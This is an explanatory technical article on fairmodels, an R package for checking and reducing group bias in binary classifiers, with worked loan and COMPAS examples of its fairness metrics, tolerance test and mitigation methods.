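# fairmodels: MI².AI's R package for detecting and reducing bias in classifiers

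## What fairmodels is and the fairness criteria it builds on

fairmodels is an open-source package for the statistical programming language R. It checks whether a binary classifier, meaning a model that sorts cases into two classes, treats groups of people such as men and women alike, and it compares several models on that score. It also contains five methods for reducing the differences it finds. Jakub Wiśniewski and Przemysław Biecek wrote it at MI².AI, a group of mathematicians and computer scientists at Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw, which Biecek formed in 2016 according to the group's staff page, *The Team*.

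A typical user would be a bank whose model learns from old loans to estimate each new applicant's probability of repaying. The bank lends to applicants whose probability is above some level. Old loan records reflect past prejudices, which the model can learn. Withholding the applicant's sex from the model does not prevent this, because other columns carry the same information. Wiśniewski and Biecek (2022) mention two examples in *fairmodels*, their article in *The R Journal*: postcodes, which stand in for race and wealth, and purchases, which stand in for gender and age. Weak clues can also be informative when combined. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook from which the package takes its criteria, that a visit to one website reveals almost nothing about the visitor's gender, while a whole browsing history allows a fairly accurate guess. Finding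 out how a model treats women therefore requires looking at its decisions about them.

### Releases and use

Version 0.1.1 reached CRAN, the central archive of R packages, on 20 August 2020. The first versions compared groups by subtracting one group's rate from another's. The developers switched to ratios a few weeks later, according to *NEWS* (2025), the change log published under the group's software account, ModelOriented. Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021) described the package in a preprint, also titled *fairmodels*, in April 2021, and the *R Journal* article came out on 27 June 2022.

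After a small release in August 2022, the package had no new release for more than three years. Version 1.2.2, released on 30 November 2025, changed a single conditional statement in the function that draws heatmaps. It was still the current version when the R Project (2026) ran its automatic checks on 26 November 2026, and it passed them. The code works and has a maintainer, but development has nearly stopped, and the project depends heavily on one person. Wiśniewski made 226 of the 234 recorded changes to the code, according to the package's catalogue entry, Wiśniewski and Biecek's *Flexible Tool for Bias Detection, Visualization, and Mitigation* (2025).

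fairmodels has a modest audience. R Observatory's package statistics page, *fairmodels*, showed about 9,600 downloads for the year to July 2026, with 1,400 in the last 90 days and 412 in the last 30, so the recent pace was a little over half the yearly average. These counts overstate the number of people because they include automatic installations. By comparison, R Observatory counted 32,700 downloads in a year for fairml, an R package for a related task. *Fair Models in Machine Learning* (Scutari, 2026) describes fairml as fitting regression models that take sensitive attributes into account from the start.

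### The gap the authors saw

When Wiśniewski and Biecek began work on fairmodels, Python users already had three popular toolkits for checking fairness: AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas. R users had a package called fairness, which computes fairness metrics for subgroups. Wiśniewski and Biecek call it very helpful, but it could not compare models, combine the metrics into totals that are easy to plot or, most importantly, quickly show whether a model is fair. Another R package, fairadapt, could only reduce bias, using a single method that alters the training data. Wiśniewski and Biecek wanted one package in which users could detect bias, try to reduce it and compare the results.

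R users now have more fairness packages to choose from. The fairness package reached version 1.2.3 in December 2025 (R Observatory, *fairness*, 2025). The mlr3fairness package, which audits and debiases models built with the mlr3 framework, arrived on CRAN in May 2022 (Balamuta, *mlr3fairness*, 2026). The fairmetrics package dates from 2025 and provides confidence intervals for its metrics (R Observatory's profile of its developer, *Jessica Gronsbell*). Python tools still draw far more attention: Fairlearn has 2,110 stars on GitHub (Ecosyste.ms, *Fairlearn*), while fairmodels has 85.

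### Classifiers, groups and the explainer

A binary classifier usually computes a probability R between 0 and 1 and then compares it with a cutoff. In Wiśniewski and Biecek's notation, the prediction Ŷ is 1 if R is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, though the user can set another cutoff, even a different one for each group. Y is the true outcome. The value 1 always stands for the favourable outcome, the one the person concerned would want, such as a rating as a good credit risk. Many lenders instead predict default and code it as 1, which reverses the meaning of "false positive".

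The protected attribute A is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that should not lead to worse treatment. The list of protected characteristics varies by country. European Union law covers disability, age, religion, property and political opinion, among others, and United States law adds pregnancy, veteran status and genetic information. The user passes each person's value of the attribute in the "protected" argument and names one group as privileged. The package compares every other group with the privileged one.

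For each group, the package then counts four kinds of case. In the bank's terms, true positives are creditworthy applicants the model approves, and false negatives are those it rejects. False positives are approved applicants who will not repay, and true negatives are rejected applicants who would not have repaid. These counts make up the group's confusion matrix, and the package computes all the statistics in the fairness check from these matrices.

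Group fairness requires such statistics to be equal between groups. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions, and a model can satisfy group fairness without satisfying it. If a lender drew lots to approve half the men and half the women, approval rates would be equal, but two nearly identical applicants could get opposite answers. fairmodels measures only group fairness, though in 2022 its developers listed methods for individual fairness among their future plans.

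None of this requires knowing how the model works inside. Different R models return their predictions in different forms, so the user wraps each model in an explainer, an object from the group's earlier package DALEX that holds the model together with its data and the true outcomes. Every explainer takes rows of data and returns probabilities in the same format. The main function, fairness_check(), needs only those probabilities, the true outcomes and the group labels, so the steps are the same for a logistic regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). Because the user supplies the group labels separately, they can also check a model that doesn't use the applicant's sex as an input.

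### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for group fairness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce them to essentially three, which Wiśniewski and Biecek adopt. In the formulas, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same value of".

- **Independence**, R ⊥ A. The score carries no information about the group. For yes-or-no decisions this means equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
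- **Separation**, R ⊥ A | Y. Among people with the same true outcome, the score carries no information about the group. Creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in every group, and so do applicants who will not repay.
- **Sufficiency**, Y ⊥ A | R. Among people with the same score, the group carries no further information about the outcome. Approved applicants repay equally often in every group, and rejected applicants would have repaid equally often too.

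Wiśniewski and Biecek illustrate the three criteria with COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Independence is fair from society's point of view because the same share of every group goes to prison. Separation is fair from the prisoner's point of view because an innocent person has the same chance of acquittal in every group. Sufficiency is fair from the judge's point of view because a convicted person is equally likely to be innocent in every group. These courtroom terms are a simplification. COMPAS forecasts behaviour and does not decide guilt, so "innocent" has to mean a defendant who would not reoffend.

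The last two views clashed in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants more often had a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that its ratings satisfied predictive parity because a high-risk rating proved right equally often in both groups. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* recounts both positions. Both claims can be true, because ProPublica compared defendants with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared defendants with the same rating. Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) then proved that the two kinds of equality are incompatible under certain conditions, a result that *Unravelling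 the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) traces back to the COMPAS dispute.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a loan, and 36 of the men and 14 of the women are creditworthy. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that is creditworthy, is 60% for men and 35% for women.

A perfect classifier approves exactly those 50 people. It satisfies separation, because every creditworthy applicant gets a loan and nobody else does. It also satisfies sufficiency, because everyone it approves repays and nobody it rejects would have. But it approves 60% of the men and 35% of the women, a ratio of 0.58, which is below the default minimum of 0.8 in fairmodels. Better prediction cannot close that gap, because the classifier already makes no errors.

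A lender who wants equal approval rates must introduce errors. To make the same 50 loans, it approves half of each group, 30 men and 20 women. Even with perfect knowledge of who will repay, it turns away six creditworthy men and lends to six women who will default. A third lender equalises error rates but predicts less well. It approves all the creditworthy applicants and, by mistake, half of the others in each group.

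| Decision rule | Approval rate, men / women | Creditworthy applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 60% / 35% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Half of each group | 50% / 50% | 83% / 100% | 0% / 23% | 100% / 70% |
| Equal error rates | 80% / 67.5% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 75% / 52% |

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove the general results behind these numbers. For each result, they assume that base rates differ between groups, which they regard as the typical case.

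If men and women repay at different overall rates, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold, with no further assumption needed. Independence means that every score is equally common among men and women, and sufficiency means that men and women with the same score are equally likely to repay. If both held, men and women would repay at the same overall rate.

For independence and separation the proof also needs a two-valued outcome and a score that has some connection with it. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the share of creditworthy applicants approved and FPR for the share of others approved. The group's approval rate is

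TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + p · (TPR − FPR).

Under separation, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Their approval rates can then be equal only if p is also the same for both groups or if TPR equals FPR. A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR approves good and bad risks equally often, so it is useless for telling them apart.

Separation and sufficiency conflict once the classifier makes any false positives. The share of approved applicants who repay is

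TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)),

so with equal error rates it is lower in the group with the lower base rate, as in the last row of the table. (If TPR is zero the shares agree, but the rejected applicants then differ between groups.) The perfect classifier escapes because its FPR is zero.

These theorems concern exact equality, whereas a tolerance allows some difference between groups. The third lender's approval rates have a ratio of 0.84, so it would pass at a threshold of 0.8, although it assesses credit less accurately than the perfect classifier, which fails.

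If scores satisfy independence or separation, decisions made with one common cutoff do too, but the same is not true of sufficiency. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that even true probabilities violate predictive parity after thresholding. Suppose a model accurately gives 30 men a repayment probability of 0.8, 15 men 0.6 and 15 men 0.2, while 15 women get 0.6 and 25 get 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank approves 45 men, of whom 33 repay (73%), and 15 women, of whom 9 repay (60%). Because fairmodels checks decisions, a gap like this does not show that the model's probabilities mean different things for men and women.

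The user has to choose a criterion or accept a balance of imperfect results. Even without a deliberate choice, ordinary training tends to produce scores that roughly satisfy sufficiency, and such scores generally violate separation. Wiśniewski and Biecek don't prescribe a single criterion, but for credit scoring they cite Kozodoi and colleagues (2021), who judged separation the most suitable.

### Differences, discrimination and passing the check

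Wiśniewski and Biecek caution that a difference between groups is not necessarily discrimination. In cardiovascular disease, for example, some treatments work better for one sex than for the other, and a model that recommends them accordingly reflects medical knowledge. They also caution that passing a fairness check does not prove a model is fair, because group metrics will not uncover every type of unfairness and the fault may lie in how people collected or labelled the data. They leave the decision whether a model is acceptable to the user.

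One reason for this caution is that the criteria depend only on how scores, outcomes and group membership occur together, and quite different causes can produce the same figures. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that selects applicants carefully from one group and carelessly from another but hires the same proportion of each, so independence holds exactly. The carelessly chosen employees then perform worse, and the company's own hiring gives their group a bad record.

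## How the package measures bias and decides whether a model passes

A fairness check is a single call to fairness_check(), which takes the explainer, the group labels and the name of the privileged group. The function calculates a set of metrics from each group's confusion matrix. If the groups are men and women and men are privileged, it then divides the women's value of each metric by the men's. The model passes on a metric if the ratio is close enough to 1.

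The protected attribute can have more than two values, in which case the model fails the metric if any one group falls outside the limits. One call can cover several models, as long as they make predictions for the same people in the same order. The function returns a "fairness object" that holds the models, their confusion matrices and the results. Users can pass this object to a later call together with a new model, for example to compare a retrained model with the old version.

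### The five default metrics

Wiśniewski and Biecek base the verdict on five metrics. In the formulas, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in one group.

- **Statistical parity** compares approval rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), which equal (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN). This is independence applied to decisions.
- **Equal opportunity** compares true-positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), which equal TP / (TP + FN). In the bank's case this is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan, and it covers half of separation.
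- **Predictive equality** compares false-positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0), which equal FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of bad risks who get a loan anyway, and it covers the other half of separation.
- **Predictive parity** compares positive predictive values, P(Y = 1 | A = a, Ŷ = 1), which equal TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of approved applicants who repay, and it covers half of sufficiency.
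- **Accuracy equality** compares the share of correct predictions, P(Ŷ = Y | A = a), which equals (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN). It belongs to none of the three criteria.

None of the five metrics covers the other half of sufficiency, which is whether rejected applicants would have repaid equally often in every group. The package calculates the relevant metric, the negative predictive value, but doesn't include it in the default check.

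The metrics use only the model's decisions, so the check can miss differences that a new cutoff would expose. Suppose a bank approves half the men and half the women at a cutoff of 0.5, but the model gives every approved man a repayment probability of 0.9 and every approved woman 0.55. The model passes the statistical parity check. If the bank raises its cutoff to 0.6, it will still approve half the men but will approve no women.

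The package's manual, also by Wiśniewski and Biecek, lists 12 metrics. Besides the default five, these are the true-negative, false-negative and false-discovery rates (each equal to 1 minus one of the five), the negative predictive value and its complement, the false omission rate, and two combined measures, the threat score and the F1 score. The program nevertheless prints that it has calculated 13 out of 13 metrics, probably because the results table in the source file *Calculate fairness metrics in groups* has 13 rows. The default verdict does not use a thirteenth metric.

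### The ratio test

Write M for any of the metrics, a for the privileged group and b for another group. The model passes on M if, for every such b,

ε < M_b / M_a < 1/ε.

The tolerance ε (epsilon) defaults to 0.8, so ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 pass. The upper limit lets the test also detect bias when the group the user called privileged has the lower rate. The package treats a model as fair only if it passes all five metrics. The printed summary shows 5/5 in green, 4/5 in yellow and anything lower in red.

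The developers switched from differences to ratios in version 0.2.0 to follow the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on selection rates, according to the change log by ModelOriented. The basic tutorial by Wiśniewski and Biecek still describes the old test, in which a metric passes if its parity loss lies between −epsilon and epsilon. Users who follow it and lower epsilon to make the test stricter will make it looser in the current version. With epsilon at 0.1, any ratio between 0.1 and 10 passes. The function in *Group metric*, which plots one metric for each group, also has an option named parity_loss that still calculates an absolute difference.

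### Parity loss and total loss

For ranking models and drawing plots, the package condenses each metric into one number, the parity loss:

parity loss of M = Σ |ln(M_i / M_a)|, summed over all groups i.

The privileged group adds nothing to the sum, because its ratio to itself is 1 and ln 1 is 0. Taking the absolute value of the logarithm gives a ratio and its inverse the same loss, whichever group has the advantage. For example, ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 both produce a loss of 0.223.

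The printed summary also gives a "total loss" for each model, which the sources define differently. In the journal article, Wiśniewski and Biecek refer to the logarithmic formula. ModelOriented's *Print Fairness Object* defines it as the sum of the ratios' distances from 1, and an example on the same page supports this definition. A custom function there adds 10 to the sum of a model's values for accuracy and true-positive rate and returns 11.867, so the two values sum to 1.867. That is about right for two ratios slightly below 1 but too high for two logarithms, which could have added up to at most 0.45 because both metrics had passed. The two definitions give similar totals when the ratios are near 1.

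### Three models of German credit

The main worked example in the journal article uses the German Credit Data, which contains 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks and nine other facts about each, including sex, age, housing and loan amount. Wiśniewski and Biecek fitted three models and checked them with men as the privileged group.

| Model | Inputs | Metrics passed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
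| Random forest | All nine | 5/5 | 0.170 |
| Logistic regression | All nine | 4/5 | 0.615 |
| Smaller logistic regression | Sex, age, checking account, credit amount | 3/5 | 0.729 |

The full logistic regression failed on predictive equality because its false-positive rate was too low for women relative to men. Among bad risks, men were more likely than women to get a loan by mistake. Whether this hurt the women is a matter of judgement, since a borrower who is going to default may be better off without the loan.

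These figures illustrate the output but are weak evidence about the models, because Wiśniewski and Biecek scored all three on the same 1,000 people they had used for training. They did this to keep the example short, and they advise users to test on separate data. The loss also depends on settings unrelated to fairness. When ModelOriented ran the same check on a random forest of 100 shallower trees, the total loss was 0.277 instead of 0.170, although that forest also passed 5/5.

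The number of passes and the total loss can also rank models differently. Suppose a bank's model approves 42 of 60 creditworthy men and 20 of 40 other men, along with 59 of 70 creditworthy women and 18 of 30 other women. All five ratios lie between 1.13 and 1.25, so the model passes all five checks with a total loss of 0.92. The logistic regression has a lower total loss, 0.615, but fails because one of its ratios is outside the limits. With two groups, a model could in principle pass every check with a total loss just under 1.25, or 1.12 if one adds the logarithms of the ratios instead.

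A low loss also doesn't mean that a model is useful. A bank that lends to everyone without assessing them has an approval rate, a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of 100% in both groups. Its accuracy and positive predictive value in each group both equal the share of applicants who repay. If 70% of men and 63% of women repay, the five ratios are 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, so the bank passes all five checks with a total loss of 0.2.

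### Six groups instead of two

The basic tutorial checks a random forest that predicts whether defendants in the COMPAS data will avoid reoffending for two years. The protected attribute is ethnicity, which has six values, and the privileged group is Caucasian. Wiśniewski and Biecek report that the forest passes two of the five metrics, with a total loss of 3.79.

The total loss in the COMPAS example is about six times that of the German logistic regression, mostly because COMPAS has more groups. Two groups give one ratio per metric, so the German total adds up five distances from 1. Six groups give five ratios per metric, so the COMPAS total adds up 25. The average distance is 0.15 for COMPAS and 0.12 for the German logistic regression. Total losses are therefore comparable only between models checked on the same groups. The number of groups also affects the number of passes, since every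 additional group is another chance to fail.

### What the plots add

The default plot shows each ratio as a bar that starts at 1, with the acceptable range in green and the rest in red. A ratio doesn't show how large the underlying rates are, so Wiśniewski and Biecek suggest starting with the metric scores plot. That plot marks the privileged group's value with a vertical line and every other group's value with a dot. Dividing a dot's value by the line's value gives the ratio in the default plot.

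The heatmap shows the parity loss of many metrics for many models at once and places similar models next to each other. In the manual's explanation of it, Wiśniewski and Biecek write that the true-positive rate and the false-negative rate must have the same parity loss, because one is 1 minus the other. This is true of differences but not of ratios, and is another leftover from when the package used differences.

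The density plot shows how each model's probabilities are distributed within each group before the cutoff turns them into decisions. It can reveal gaps between groups that the five metrics miss. In the German example, women's scores were lower than men's under all three models, including the random forest that passed all five metrics, and the gap was largest for the full logistic regression.

Two further plots vary the cutoff. One moves a common cutoff for all groups from 0 to 1 in 101 steps and draws the parity loss at each. The other varies one group's cutoff and keeps the rest fixed, which helps users who are considering separate cutoffs to reduce bias. Another plot sets a performance measure, such as accuracy, against the parity loss of a chosen metric. It shows when a model has low parity loss but performs poorly, as can happen if a bank lends to everybody.

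For models that predict a number instead of a class, the experimental function fairness_check_regression(), which dates from May 2021, uses auxiliary logistic regressions to estimate independence, separation and sufficiency. Values close to 1 indicate little difference between groups, but the manual warns that the auxiliary models may fail to converge.

### Small rates and their complements

When rates are small, a small difference between groups can produce a large ratio. Suppose a bank wrongly approves 2% of the men and 3% of the women who will default. The ratio is 1.5, so the model fails on predictive equality. The true-negative rates for the same decisions are 98% and 97%, and their ratio of 0.99 would pass. False-positive rates of 50% and 60% also pass, with a ratio of 1.2, although the gap is ten percentage points rather than one.

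The effect can also hide a large disparity. The COMPAS tutorial prints the true-positive rates of a second random forest, which uses only the number of prior offences and whether the defendant is under 25. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the forest correctly predicted this for 67.0% of African Americans and 81.5% of Caucasians, a ratio of 0.82, which passes. But it wrongly predicted reoffending for the other 33.0% and 18.5%, a ratio of 1.79. This disparity resembles ProPublica's original complaint about COMPAS. A user who looks only at the five default metrics will see a pass on equal opportunity, although the package also calculates the false-negative rate, which would show the problem.

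### The four-fifths rule outside its field

The limit of 0.8 comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns selection rates, which correspond to statistical parity. It doesn't justify using the same margin for accuracy or false positives, where it can be far too wide. If a model is right about 95% of men and 77% of women, the ratio is 0.81 and the model passes on accuracy, although its error rate is more than four times as high for women.

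fairmodels also departs from the rule in its choice of comparison. The guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, whereas the package uses whichever group the user has named as privileged. Suppose a company hires 50% of applicants from group A, 42% from group B and 60% from group C. With A as the privileged group, the ratios are 0.84 and 1.2, and the model passes on statistical parity. Compared with C, as the guidelines require, group B has a ratio of 0.7 and falls below the limit. With only two groups the problem disappears, because the upper limit of 1.25 is the same test in reverse.

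Wiśniewski and Biecek acknowledge that they extended the rule from selection rates to all metrics, and that the original has caveats about sample size and about the boundary itself. They still consider it an excellent guideline. They respond that users can adjust epsilon and should consider in each case whether a different limit fits better. This is a fair reply to concerns about the number 0.8. But each call applies one epsilon to all five metrics, so a user who wants a tight limit for accuracy and a loose one for false positives has to run the check twice and print different metrics each time.

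### Sampling error

Changing epsilon does not help with small groups. fairmodels treats each ratio as exact and does not show how much chance might have affected it. Another R package, jfa, tests whether the differences between groups are statistically significant and adds a 95% confidence interval to each ratio. jfa's tutorial *Algorithmic fairness* applies these tests to COMPAS's own predictions for 6,172 defendants. Here a false positive is someone who COMPAS wrongly predicted would reoffend.

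Only 31 of the defendants were Asian and 11 were Native American. The Asian false-positive rate was 0.39 times the Caucasian rate, far outside fairmodels' limits. But the confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 1.26, so the data are compatible with anything from a large advantage for Asian defendants to a slight disadvantage. The ratio is based on two false positives among the Asian defendants who did not reoffend. With three more, it would have been 0.98 and passed easily.

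For the 3,175 African American defendants, the false-positive ratio was 1.87, with an interval of 1.76 to 1.99, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The jfa results also showed a clear difference in predictive parity, with a ratio of 1.15 and an interval of 1.11 to 1.19, but fairmodels would pass it because the ratio is below 1.25. A careful user needs both a significance test, to judge whether a difference is likely to be real, and a tolerance, to judge whether it is large.

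The fairmetrics package calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. For accuracy parity, for example, it draws 2,500 random resamples of the data by default, as CRAN's *Fairness Evaluation Metrics with Confidence Intervals* (2025) documents. Users of fairmodels can do something similar by hand, because the fairness object contains each group's confusion matrix, which has all the counts needed for a standard test of two proportions.

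## How the package reduces bias, and what each method costs

When a model fails the check, the user can try another algorithm or other input columns, but the new model may fail too. fairmodels therefore offers five methods for reducing bias directly. Three are pre-processing methods, which change the training data or the weight of each row before the user retrains the model. The other two are post-processing methods, which change the model's outputs. They need no retraining, but the bank has to know each applicant's sex when it makes the decision.

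### Disparate impact remover

The disparate impact remover adjusts numeric columns whose distributions differ between groups. For each column the user names, it computes a common distribution as close as possible to the groups' distributions, then replaces each person's value with the one that has the same rank in the common distribution as the original had within the person's group. Suppose the median age is 40 for men, 30 for women and 35 in the common distribution. After full repair, the median man and the median woman are both listed as 35, and each group keeps its order by age. The lambda setting controls the degree of repair, from 0 (almost none) to 1 (identical distributions).

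The method does not target a particular metric, and it reduces bias only to the extent that the model relied on the repaired columns. It cannot repair text columns. For example, the Adult data, a standard set of US income records that comes with the package, has a relationship column with values such as "Husband" and "Wife". These reveal a person's sex even if the user deletes the sex column and repairs every numeric one.

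The function sorts each group's values into at most 101 bins, and never more bins than the group has distinct values. Wiśniewski and Biecek warn in the manual that a small group with few distinct values gets few bins, which distorts its data considerably. The function also returns only a repaired table, with no rule for repairing the next month's applicant data the same way.

### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves the data alone and tells the training algorithm to count some rows more than others. Each combination of group and outcome gets the weight

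w(a, y) = P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y),

which is the frequency it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. In the earlier example of 100 loan applicants, 60% are men and 50% are creditworthy, so one would expect 30 creditworthy men. There are 36, and each gets a weight of 30/36, or 0.83.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
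| Creditworthy men | 36 | 30 | 0.83 |
| Other men | 24 | 30 | 1.25 |
| Creditworthy women | 14 | 20 | 1.43 |
| Other women | 26 | 20 | 0.77 |

With these weights, half the men and half the women count as creditworthy. The aim is statistical parity, but equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal approval rates. If the other columns identified creditworthy applicants perfectly, a model could fit the data without error under any weights, and it would still approve 36 men and 14 women. According to the manual, reweighting can also worsen other fairness metrics and accuracy.

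*Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on artificial data generated under a privacy guarantee, provides some evidence for reweighting. Of the pre-processing methods tested, reweighting gave the most stable improvements, while the disparate impact remover did little to correct bias.

### Resampling

Resampling uses the same weights to add and remove rows, so it also works with algorithms that do not accept weights. In the example, it drops rows to reduce creditworthy men from 36 to 30 and non-creditworthy women from 26 to 20. It duplicates rows to increase non-creditworthy men from 24 to 30 and creditworthy women from 14 to 20.

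The uniform version picks these rows at random. The preferential version ranks people by a predicted probability and picks them by their distance from the cutoff. Kamiran and Calders, who devised the method, trained a separate model to do the ranking, but in fairmodels the user supplies the probabilities. The result therefore depends on a second model, which may be biased.

Both versions target statistical parity. In both, copied rows add no new information, and *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) warns that a model can overfit the duplicated minority cases. Setting aside test data before resampling prevents copies of one person from ending up in both the training and test sets, which would make the model look better than it is.

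### The reject-option pivot

The pivot changes decisions about people near the cutoff, where the model is least certain. The user sets how far this zone extends on each side of the cutoff with the parameter theta. With a cutoff of 0.6 and a theta of 0.1, the zone runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A woman at 0.56 moves to 0.64 and gets the loan, while a man at 0.64 moves to 0.56 and is refused. Women above the cutoff and men below it keep their probabilities. Wiśniewski and Biecek do not tie the pivot to one metric, since changing uncertain predictions may improve several. The pivot always favors the group not named as privileged, so naming the wrong group widens the gap.

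The new probabilities are useful only for the yes-or-no decision. One woman's probability rises from 0.51 to 0.69 and another's from 0.59 to 0.61, so the weaker applicant now ranks higher. A bank that also used these probabilities to set interest rates would charge the stronger applicant more.

The function changes the predictions stored in the explainer but not the model's predict function, which handles new applicants. Wiśniewski logged this limitation on ModelOriented's issue list in September 2020. It still applies in version 1.2.2, and according to the manual, the resulting explainer should be used only within fairmodels. Users can get the same decisions as the pivot by applying two separate cutoffs to the original model's predictions. In the example, the bank would require more than 0.5 for women and at least 0.7 for men.

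### Separate cutoffs

The fifth method lets the user choose a cutoff for each group. The function ceteris_paribus_cutoff() varies one group's cutoff, adds up the parity loss of the chosen metrics at each value, and marks the value with the smallest sum on a plot. The user can then pass that cutoff to fairness_check().

This is the only one of the five methods that can target any metric the user chooses. A bank that wants separation, for instance, can minimise the combined loss for true-positive and false-positive rates. But the search measures only differences between groups, so the best cutoff by this measure may produce many bad loans. It can also fail if a model gives only a few distinct scores. If 15 women score 0.6 and the other 25 score 0.2, the bank can approve only none, 15 or all 40 of them.

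Separate cutoffs conflict with individual fairness, because two similar applicants with the same score can get different decisions. Some would also object that the method punishes members of the privileged group for something they cannot control. Wiśniewski and Biecek concede that this is "a valid point" and advise users to keep the drawbacks in mind. They raise the objection only for separate cutoffs, but it applies equally to the pivot.

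### Results on German credit and Adult income

In the journal article, Wiśniewski and Biecek tried resampling and the pivot on the logistic regression for the German credit data. The model had passed four of the five metrics, and with either method it passed all five. They set the pivot's theta to 0.05, which amounts to cutoffs of 0.45 for women and 0.55 for men.

The test was easy because the model had failed only on its false-positive rate, which was too low for women relative to men, and the pivot closes such a gap almost automatically. It approves more women near the cutoff, some of whom will default, and rejects some men who would have defaulted. Again, there was no separate test set.

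In a CRAN tutorial, the developers use a harder dataset, Adult, to predict which of 32,561 people earn more than $50,000 a year. They removed the sex column, trained a gradient boosting model (one that adds up many small decision trees), and checked it with men as the privileged group. Its predictions were correct for 86% of people, but it passed only two fairness metrics, with the largest gap in statistical parity. The developers then tried all five methods, including both versions of resampling.

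| Method | Metrics passed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/5 | 2.03 |
| Disparate impact remover, four columns | 3/5 | 1.78 |
| Reweighting | 4/5 | 1.20 |
| Uniform resampling | 2/5 | 1.09 |
| Preferential resampling | 2/5 | 2.64 |
| Pivot, theta 0.1 | 3/5 | 1.34 |
| Cutoff of 0.25 for women | 2/5 | 1.05 |

No method produced a model that passed all five metrics. The developers preferred reweighting, which passed the most and failed only statistical parity, the metric it is designed to improve. The separate cutoff and uniform resampling had the two lowest total losses, but neither model passed more metrics than the original.

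Preferential resampling raised the total loss from 2.03 to 2.64, the highest of all the models. According to the tutorial, it was the best method for statistical parity, so the increase came from the other metrics. A user who looked only at approval rates would have picked this model.

### Trade-offs between metrics and with accuracy

These side effects occur because a model can bring approval rates closer together only by approving more women who do not meet the standard, rejecting more men who do, or both. Approving more women who do not meet the standard raises the false-positive rate for women and tends to lower the share of approved women who repay. If those figures were similar for men and women before, they now differ.

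Accuracy usually falls too, as in the earlier loan example, where equal approval rates required errors. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), a large study of eight mitigation methods for tabular data, found that they involve zero-sum trade-offs, in which one group gains what another loses.

The loss of accuracy can be smaller than it looks if the records are biased. Suppose an employer's old performance ratings undervalued women. A model that rates women higher will disagree with those ratings more often, and so score as less accurate, even though it judges the women more correctly. Wiśniewski and Biecek cite research by Wick and colleagues (2019) in which controlling for biased labels could improve both fairness and performance. Users cannot determine from the records alone whether a measured loss of accuracy is real or results from bias in the records.

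### FairPAN: fairness during training

All five methods work before or after training. For in-processing, the group has a separate R package called FairPAN, short for Fair Predictive Adversarial Network. It trains two neural networks against each other. The classifier predicts the outcome, and an adversary tries to guess each person's sex from the classifier's prediction. The adversary minimises its own error, L_adversary, while the classifier minimises

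L_classifier − λ · L_adversary.

The classifier's loss therefore falls when the adversary predicts sex poorly. A larger λ (lambda) puts more weight on hiding sex and less on predicting the outcome. This λ is unrelated to the one in the disparate impact remover. The two networks first train separately and then train in alternation. If the adversary does no better than chance, the classifier's predictions carry little information about sex, which corresponds to independence.

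The tutorial, ModelOriented's *FairPAN*, uses a 2% sample of the Adult data and a lambda of 130. Over 17 rounds, the adversary's accuracy fell from 62% to 50%, and the ratio of women's to men's positive predictions rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The developers put the accuracy loss at 1.2%, but the printed accuracies are 81.4% and 79.1%, a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

Even that figure understates the loss in performance. The test set had 172 people, of whom 37 earned more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been right 135 times. The ordinary network was right 140 times and FairPAN 136, only one more than this baseline. FairPAN identified 12 of the 37 high earners, compared with 19 for the ordinary network. The improved parity ratio is also based on only 23 people whom FairPAN predicted to be high earners.

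Equal opportunity also got worse. ModelOriented attributes this to an increase in true and false positives, but the printed results imply that overall, true positives fell from 19 to 12 and false positives from 14 to 11. In their announcement, reposted on R-bloggers as *FairPAN*, the developers call the package better than other methods because it reduces performance less. The example compares FairPAN only with an ordinary network, so it does not support this claim.

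### Two other approaches in R

In the mlr3fairness package, mitigation methods such as reweighting are steps in a pipeline that the user trains, tunes and tests as a unit (Pfisterer, Wei and colleagues, 2023, *Fairness Audits and Debiasing Using mlr3fairness*). The same pipeline then makes predictions for new people, which avoids the difficulty with the pivot in fairmodels. Unlike fairmodels, mlr3fairness also has a post-processing method for separation, which randomly flips some predictions in each group.

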